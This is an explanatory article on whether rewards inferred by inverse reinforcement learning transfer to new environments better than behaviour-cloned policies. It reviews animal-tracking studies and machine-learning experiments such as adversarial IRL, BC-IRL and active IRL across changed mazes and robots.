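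Yamaguchi and colleagues used the tracks to infer how valuable each combination of temperature and rate of temperature change was to a worm, then calculated the reward from those values. They divided the data into nine parts and predicted each part from the other eight. Including the rate of change improved the predictions, so the worms were evidently responding to it. Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 or 25 °C also ended up near 20 °C.

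However, all three temperature ranges contributed data to the fit, and the simulated worms followed the fitted values directly instead of re-planning from the reward. Researchers could test transfer with the same data by leaving out the middle plate, inferring a reward from the other two, which together cover all its temperatures, and predicting where worms on the middle plate would go. Leaving out the warmest plate would be a harder test, because the other two provide no data above 23 °C.

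The study also shows that a reward can depend on an animal's history. Worms raised at 20 °C without food avoided that temperature, so simulated unfed worms would have gone to the wrong place if they had followed the reward inferred from fed worms.

### Mice in a maze

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) analysed two groups of ten mice that had spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 positions. One group was thirsty and could find water at one of the dead ends. The method inferred several maps of the reward at each position and let their influence vary during a trip. For the thirsty mice, one map rewarded reaching the water and another rewarded returning home. Home became more attractive than water after about six seconds.

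Ashwood and colleagues fitted their model to 160 trips and used it to predict another 40. It predicted them far better than IRL methods with a single fixed reward, which is good evidence that the mice's goals changed during a trip. But the test trips took place in the same maze, and the model was compared only with other IRL methods and random choice, not with a policy copied from the mice's behavior.

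The inferred reward is also tied to a position in the maze, not to what the mouse finds there. If someone moved the water, a simulated mouse that re-planned using the same inferred rewards would still go to the dead end where the water used to be. Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge that generalising across positions would require extending the method to learn a description of each position.

Later studies have made the inferred rewards more realistic. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) model an animal that switches between goals and whose rewards depend on where it has recently been. On two sets of animal data, their method outperformed versions that ignored history. They also point out that a popular type of model that predicts an animal's next state directly from its current one amounts to behaviour cloning when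 the outcome of every action is certain. Researchers could therefore use existing methods to fit both a reward and a cloned policy to the same mice, then change the arena and compare the two models' predictions.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers a reward by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next, the same step that would separate the value of food from the value of the gravel leading to it. The researchers checked the recovered rewards by plotting them. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a more independent check, comparing rewards inferred from freely exploring mice with their levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The correlation is strongest when the model lets rewards vary randomly with a skewed distribution. This is evidence that the inferred rewards reflect something in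 the brain, but rewards that match dopamine in one arena could still predict movement poorly in another.

Some researchers have also applied IRL to groups of animals. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) compares the movements of real guppies with simulated ones, and *MA-UITD* (2026) extends reward inference to continuous social behaviour.

### Has anyone compared the two approaches directly?

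No published study appears to have fitted both a selection model and a reward model to the same tracks, used the reward to re-plan movement in a new landscape, and checked both models' predictions against animals living there.

Villeneuve, Dulude-de Broin and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving the integrity of the Canadian northern ecosystems*, proposed a comparison that would have partly addressed this question, but the paper reports no results. They had 687,129 locations from 21 Arctic foxes on Bylot Island, recorded every four minutes. They objected that an SSF treats steps as independent and can't reproduce the home ranges in which foxes live. They planned to start with a simulated fox that ignored the future, which they expected to behave much like an SSF, and then build one that planned ahead. They would have scored the models on unseen tracks and on features such as home-range size.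 Ecologists were to help design the reward, so if the planning fox had scored better, the improvement could not have been credited to inferred rewards alone.

*MoveBench* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of movement forecasts so far, does not include IRL. It uses 2.6 million GPS locations from more than 800 animals of 110 species to test a standard SSF, an SSF with a small neural network, and two deep-learning models. All four predict the next location without inferring a reward, so they are copied policies. Most usually beat a random walk when predicting later movements of the animals they were fitted to. For other animals in the same populations, most did not consistently beat it, and the model that had performed best on the fitted animals performed worst.

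A copied policy can therefore fail on new animals even in the same landscape. A fair test has to separate errors caused by new animals from errors caused by a new place.

### A test that could settle it

A version with mice would be relatively cheap. The labyrinth branches like a tree, so there is only one direct route to the water. Researchers could fit a reward and a copied policy to trips in the original maze, then open a passage between two branches that shortens the route. Re-planning from the reward predicts that thirsty mice will start using the passage once they discover it. The copied policy predicts that they will keep to the old route, because the trips used to fit it include no examples of the new turn. The water and the old positions stay the same, so a reward attached to positions is good enough for this test.

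With wild animals, a new fence or wildlife crossing could serve the same purpose if ecologists had tracked the animals beforehand, because it would change the routes to food while leaving the food roughly the same. Both models should use the same features, limits on movement and stand-ins for hunger or fear, so that they differ only in planning. The researchers should also fix every setting, including how much the animal cares about later steps, before looking at any tracks from the changed landscape.

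The training tracks should come from at least two different layouts. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that rewards can transfer even if the data don't fully identify them, provided that the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A transition matrix lists where each action is likely to lead. The layouts should differ widely, because two nearly identical environments may satisfy the condition and still leave a reversed reward almost as plausible as the true one.

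Scoring should cover both single steps and the time spent in each habitat, since a model can predict the next step well and still mispredict habitat use over a season. For steps, Kay and colleagues use the *energy score*, which is the average distance between the forecast locations and the true one, minus half the average distance between two randomly drawn forecast locations. Lower scores are better. Suppose an animal is equally likely to go to either of two patches 10 km apart. A forecast split evenly between the patches scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, while a forecast that puts the animal halfway between them scores 5, even though both are wrong by 5 km on average.

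For example, the copied policy might mispredict habitat use by 8 percentage points for new animals in the original landscape and by 20 in the changed one, while re-planning with the reward is off by 7 and 11. The reward's advantage would then grow from 1 point to 9, which would support the claim that rewards transfer better. If its error rose to 19 instead, the advantage would stay at 1 point, and re-planning would have given no extra protection against the change.

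The researchers would need to repeat this in many landscapes. The 72 transfers between Montana elk herds had scores from −0.93 to 1.00, so a single pair of herds could have supported almost any conclusion. They should also score the first weeks after a change separately from later ones. Animals still following their old routes will make the copied policy look better at first, even if they later find and use the new route.

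## Do inferred rewards beat copied policies in machine-learning tests?

Machine-learning researchers have compared inferred rewards with copied policies directly, which ecologists haven't. They give a simulated expert a reward they chose, infer a reward from its behaviour, change the environment, and check whether re-planning from the inferred reward works better than a copied policy. It often does, sometimes by a wide margin. But in the most direct comparison so far, a reward inferred from a single environment did worse in new environments than a copied policy. Inverse reinforcement learning generalizes better than behaviour cloning only under conditions that took researchers years to work out, though *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces it as "a more generalizable alternative".

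### A bonus that no record can expose

The main obstacle is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a large family of them. Take any reward r and give every place s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Then define

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next place and γ is the discount. This is known as *shaping*. The agent gains the potential of a place when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. After discounting, the two cancel, so the best behaviour stays the same whatever the potentials are.

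Suppose the cyclist cares only about time and loses 1 point per minute, and γ is 1. A left turn from home leads to a bridge and a right turn leads to a park, and both routes continue to the station. The bridge has a potential of 10, and every other place has a potential of 0.

| Move | True reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, home to bridge | −2 | +10 | 8 |
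| Bridge to station | −3 | −10 | −13 |
| Turn right, home to park | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Park to station | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Both rewards give the bridge route a total of −5 and the park route −9, so the engineer could not identify the true reward from any record of the cyclist's rides, however long.

Then roadworks turn the left-hand street into a loop that returns the cyclist home after two minutes. Under the true reward, the best plan is to ride through the park. But if the engineer has stored the shaped reward as "8 points for turning left at home", re-planning will send the cyclist round the block forever, collecting 8 points a lap. This happens because the points are attached to an action whose outcome can change. If the engineer recalculated the bonus for the new destination, it would do no harm, because a turn that starts and ends at home doesn't change the potential.

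An inferred reward can even be a copied policy in disguise. Let the reward for each action be ln π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. The maximum-entropy formula for the value of a place then becomes

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(ln π(a|s) + γV(s′)).

If V is zero everywhere, the right-hand side is the logarithm of the sum of the expert's probabilities, which is ln 1 = 0, so the equation holds wherever the actions lead. Re-planning from this reward therefore returns exactly the expert's old policy in every environment, so the reward transfers no better than cloning even though it explains the behaviour perfectly.

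### Moving a wall and disabling an ant's legs

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an unrestricted version of their method would learn this same reward. To prevent this, they made the reward depend only on the agent's state, such as its position, and not on its action.

Their method, *adversarial IRL*, trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from those of a practising agent, while the agent learns to fool the classifier. The classifier scores each move by

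g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

which has the same form as a shaped reward. The idea is that h absorbs the shaping and leaves the true reward in g. After training, the researchers discard h and keep g.

They tested this in two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall during training and the right side in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. For comparison, they transferred a policy learned by *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which also trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's, but doesn't recover a reward. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

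| What the researchers transferred | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy (GAIL) | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Inferred reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Inferred reward for states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward closed 98% of the gap between the copied policy and the true reward in the maze, and about half of the gap for the ant. The disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown. Adversarial IRL and GAIL did about equally well in standard tests with no change of environment, so the reward's advantage appeared only when something changed, as the claim about rewards predicts.

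The inferred reward in the second row, which could depend on actions, did no better than the copied policy in the maze and only slightly better for the ant. So inferring a reward wasn't enough. The researchers also had to know that the true reward depended only on the state, or nearly so. Restricting the reward this way can lower performance on tasks it doesn't suit. On a simulated running task without transfer, it cut the method's score from 1,840 to 892.

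### Objections and a defence

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other researchers had argued that the method imitated experts poorly, that its rewards transferred poorly even with a more efficient learning algorithm, and that its proof relied on an idealised condition.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the critics used the wrong learning algorithm for transfer. Soft actor-critic, the more efficient algorithm, gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. They show that if the expert was not pursuing such a bonus, the inferred reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the original environment. They recommend inferring the reward with an algorithm without the bonus, then using soft actor-critic to re-plan in the new environment.

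They tested this combination on five changes of environment, three in mazes and two with ants, including one ant whose legs had doubled in length. It clearly outperformed the alternatives, including a cloned policy, and did nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. This result is a good answer to the second criticism. It also means that whether a reward transfers can depend on a technical choice that most users would think affects only speed.

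Their answer to the third criticism is less convincing. Fu and colleagues had required every pair of states in the environment to be linked by a chain in which each state shares a predecessor with the next. Zhang and colleagues found a three-state counterexample and proposed a stricter condition, that the rank of P − I be one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states and I is the identity matrix.

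*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a reversed-reward example with two training environments. One of them satisfies both conditions, but the method still fails there. The choice of action makes no difference in that environment, so the expert would behave the same way if the reward were reversed. Restricting the reward to states can't rule out the reversed reward, because it also depends only on the state.

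Fu and colleagues' argument does hold when the outcome of every action is certain and the agent's choices lead to different places. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses random matrix theory to argue that the method can separate the reward from the environment.

### Little guidance away from the demonstrations

Shaping matters when the consequences of actions change, but inferred rewards can also fail when only the agent's starting point or target changes. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods cause this failure by raising the reward at states the expert visited and lowering it elsewhere. The resulting reward is enough to imitate the expert but gives an agent little guidance in places the expert never went.

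Their simplest example is an agent that moves across a flat surface to a goal in the centre. Four demonstrations approach the goal from different directions and form an X. Adversarial IRL inferred a reward that was high along the X and uniformly low elsewhere, so an agent that started between the arms got no guidance about which way to go. After 5 million practice steps, the agent's average squared distance from the goal at the end of a run was 0.53. After 15 million, it was 0.08. The reward peaked in roughly the right place, but the agent needed a lot of practice to find the peak.

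The researchers' alternative, BC-IRL, repeatedly lets an agent practise with a reward, compares the agent's actions with the expert's, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. Because the agent explores while it practises, the reward has to be useful beyond the demonstrated states. On the flat surface, BC-IRL inferred a reward that rose smoothly towards the goal from every side, and the agent ended within 0.04 of the goal.

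A test with a simulated robot arm provides stronger evidence because it includes a cloned policy. The arm had to reach a target. The 100 demonstrations used targets inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and the test targets came from larger cubes. For each of the two rewards, a new agent practised in the test setting before the researchers scored it.

| Side of the test cube | Share of targets outside the original cube | BC-IRL reward | Adversarial IRL reward | Cloned policy |
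|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 49% | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 0.40 m | 88% | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 95% | 76% | 34% | 35% |

At 0.40 metres, both rewards easily beat the cloned policy. At 0.55 metres, the reward from adversarial IRL no longer had any advantage, and it did slightly worse than the policy that the same method had learned during training, which succeeded 38% of the time. Whether inferred rewards transfer better than policies therefore depends on the method and on how far the new situation is from the old ones, which a test at the middle distance alone would not have shown.

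Part of the cloned policy's disadvantage may come from compounding errors, which can occur even when the environment stays the same. A small mistake takes the policy to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives T²ε as the standard upper bound on how far the policy's performance falls below the expert's, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate on the states the expert visited. If the policy could learn from the states it visits itself, the bound would be Tε. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bounds are 4 and 0.2.

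### Why one environment is rarely enough

Behaviour in one environment is not enough to determine a reward that can depend on both state and action. With 20 states and five actions in each, such a reward consists of 100 numbers. The expert's policy gives five probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so only four per state are free, or 80 in total. Even an observer who knew the policy exactly would therefore be 20 numbers short. The missing numbers are the potentials, Φ, one for each state.

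A second environment can supply them if the same expert acts in it with the same reward. A few rides after the roadworks would expose the cyclist's false bonus, because a cyclist who really got 8 points for turning left would keep circling the block. GFR models need several landscapes for a similar reason.

With 20 states, the shaping changes that are undetectable in one environment form a 20-dimensional space. Adding the same constant to every reward is undetectable in every environment, but it is harmless. Two environments therefore determine the rewards up to that constant if their two spaces overlap only in constant shifts, which means that together they span 20 + 20 − 1 = 39 dimensions. For n states, the required number is 2n − 1.

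Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) showed that this condition isn't enough in practice, because observers can only estimate the policy from a limited number of demonstrations. As an analogy, each environment narrows the reward down to a line on a sheet of paper, and the true reward is where the two lines cross. If the lines cross at right angles, a small error in one moves the crossing point only a little, but if they are almost parallel, the same error can move it a long way. The nearly parallel lines still cross at one point, so the condition holds, but the estimate is useless. This is how a reversed reward could fit two environments nearly as well as the true one.

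They therefore measure how different two environments are by the angles between their spaces of reward changes that don't affect behavior. Using this measure, they prove that a reward inferred from at least two sufficiently different environments will transfer to any other, with an error that depends on how well the reward explains the demonstrations. They also prove that a reward inferred from a single environment will transfer to others that differ from it only slightly.

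The second guarantee means that one environment is sometimes enough. For example, an engineer who expects a slightly slower road can reasonably rely on a month of rides in the original city. Prior knowledge can also replace a second environment, as the state-only restriction did in the maze. Another option is to accept the ambiguity and plan with an average of the rewards that fit the data, as in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025).

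### A thousand unfamiliar environments

According to the theory, a reward inferred from one environment could transfer badly. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compared such a reward directly with a cloned policy. They generated sets of ten small environments, each with 20 states and five actions. The environments in each set shared a reward but differed in where the actions led. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 new environments.

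The researchers used two main kinds of training set. In a uniform set, every environment differed from the others to about the same degree. In an arbitrary set, some environments were much alike and others were unlike all the rest. Each score below is the loss compared with the best possible behaviour, in the worst of the 1,000 environments, so lower is better.

| Method | Training environments | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
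|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloned policy | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Single robust policy (RIME) | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Inferred reward | All ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferred reward | Chosen by the method | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With one training environment, the cloned policy beat the inferred reward on both sets. The reward explained the expert's behaviour where it was observed, but it also contained arbitrary potentials that influenced the new plans. A cloned policy at least repeats behaviour that worked before. The score records only the worst case, so the reward may have done better in a typical environment. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards are inherently transferable.

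With several training environments, inferred rewards did better than copied policies, but most of the improvement on the uniform set came from the variety of environments. RIME, which trains one policy to imitate experts from different environments and infers no reward to re-plan from, reduced the loss from 15.1 to 4.9. Using an inferred reward instead reduced it further, to 3.2.

On the arbitrary set, a reward inferred from all ten environments in turn was barely better than a policy cloned from one. The large gain came from choosing which environments to watch the expert in. After each demonstration, the method estimates which parts of the reward are still uncertain and how strongly they would affect the best behaviour in each environment, then requests the next demonstration where the effect would be largest. The researchers prove that the loss across the available environments then shrinks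 roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In an unfamiliar environment, some error can remain even after many more demonstrations, because behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveals.

With sets of 100 mazes, the method needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because an expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another.

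When the training environments all gave the same information about the reward, every method, including imitation, did about equally well. Copied policies are therefore a reasonable choice when the new environment is much like the old one, and they are simpler because they don't require inferring a reward or re-planning.

### New combinations of goals and surroundings

Researchers have also recently tried to find a description of the task that stays the same when the environment changes. In 2025, Gui and Doshi introduced TraIRL, which learns an abstract description of states from several versions of a task and defines the reward on that description. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) tested TraIRL on four simulated walking and swimming robots. When only the physics changed and the goal stayed the same, TraIRL achieved 96% to 98% of the expert's score. When the goal and the physics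 had each appeared in training, but never together, it achieved only 50% to 57%.

The paper's new method, ConTraIRL, learns separate descriptions for goals and for physics and then combines them. It raised scores on new combinations to between 93% and 97%. However, it was given 20% of the states from one expert's run in the target environment. On one robot, the score fell from 95% to 53% with half as many of these states, to 27% with a quarter as many, and to 4% with none. Every other method in the comparison also failed without them, scoring 6% or less.

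This dependence makes sense because ConTraIRL rewards a state for resembling the states that experts visited at the same stage of the task. If the new combination leads an expert through unfamiliar states, nothing in the reward identifies them as good. The reward is closer to a measure of resemblance to an expert than to a goal such as reaching a place. The researchers say that transfer without any target data is outside the scope of their work.

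The comparison also included a method that matches the expert's states without learning an explicit reward. With the same 20% of target states, it scored between 88% and 90%, so learning a reward gave only a small advantage. The advantage was larger in tests where simulated robots fed people, gave them drinks or scratched an itch while obstacles were in new positions. ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of these trials, compared with 31% for the method without an explicit reward. TraIRL, which also learns a reward, succeeded in only 4%, which suggests that the choice of inference method mattered more than whether the method learned a reward.

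### From a better reward to a better decision

Even with a single agreed reward, errors in estimating it can carry over into the new environment. The usual procedure is to infer the reward from demonstrations, then treat it as exact when planning. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves both problems together, so that the planning step can correct some of the error in the inference step. The paper proves that this removes the direct effect of a poor fit to the source environment, though errors from misjudging how either environment works remain.

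One test used a simulator of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The methods had 2,500 episodes from the source environment and 25,000 from the target. Solving the problems together reduced the average squared error in estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from choosing the wrong treatments hardly changed, falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

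A decision depends only on how the values of the actions available in a state compare, so an error that raises or lowers them all equally does not change the decision. This helps explain the contrast, and Hao and colleagues had expected a smaller gain in decisions than in values. Still, their results are a reason not to judge transfer by how closely an inferred reward or value matches the true one, because what matters is the behaviour it produces.

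They also avoid the shaping problem by making an assumption. They decide in advance what the reward for giving no treatment is, which lets them choose one reward from all those that fit. If that assumption were wrong, the inferred reward could explain every decision in the source environment and still mislead in the target, however much data they had. They compared two ways of transferring a reward, so their experiment doesn't show whether either is better than copying a policy.

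### How the tests favour rewards

In all these experiments the expert is a computer program, and in most of them the researchers trained or designed it to maximise a reward. Villin and colleagues use the most idealised expert, which follows exactly the formula that their inference method assumes, including the amount of randomness in its choices. Habits and hidden internal states don't affect its choices, and its reward is the same in every environment. Villin and colleagues' guarantees, like those of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, extend to imperfect experts, but with an additional error that grows as the expert departs further from the best behaviour.

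The inference methods also get a suitable way to represent the reward. Villin and colleagues give every state and action its own reward value, so the true reward is always among the candidates. This has a drawback for the reward too, because the method can't apply what it learns about one state to another. A short list of the right features would leave fewer values to estimate and might make a single environment sufficient. But if the list omitted something the expert cared about, more demonstrations couldn't fix the resulting errors. ConTraIRL receives labels for the goal, the physics and the stage of the task, although its designers found that it tolerates some mistakes in them.

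The biggest advantage that inferred rewards have in these tests is re-planning. Villin and colleagues compute the best behaviour exactly from a complete description of each new environment. Fu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Szot and colleagues let a new agent practise in the changed environment, while the copied policy has to act there without practice. Some of the improvement they credit to rewards may therefore come from the extra experience. The comparison is still fair, because the ability to use such experience is one of the main reasons to want a reward. But the experiments compare a reward plus a good model or simulator of the new environment with a policy that has neither. An engineer who has the reward but only a poor model of the new environment should expect a smaller advantage, and possibly none.
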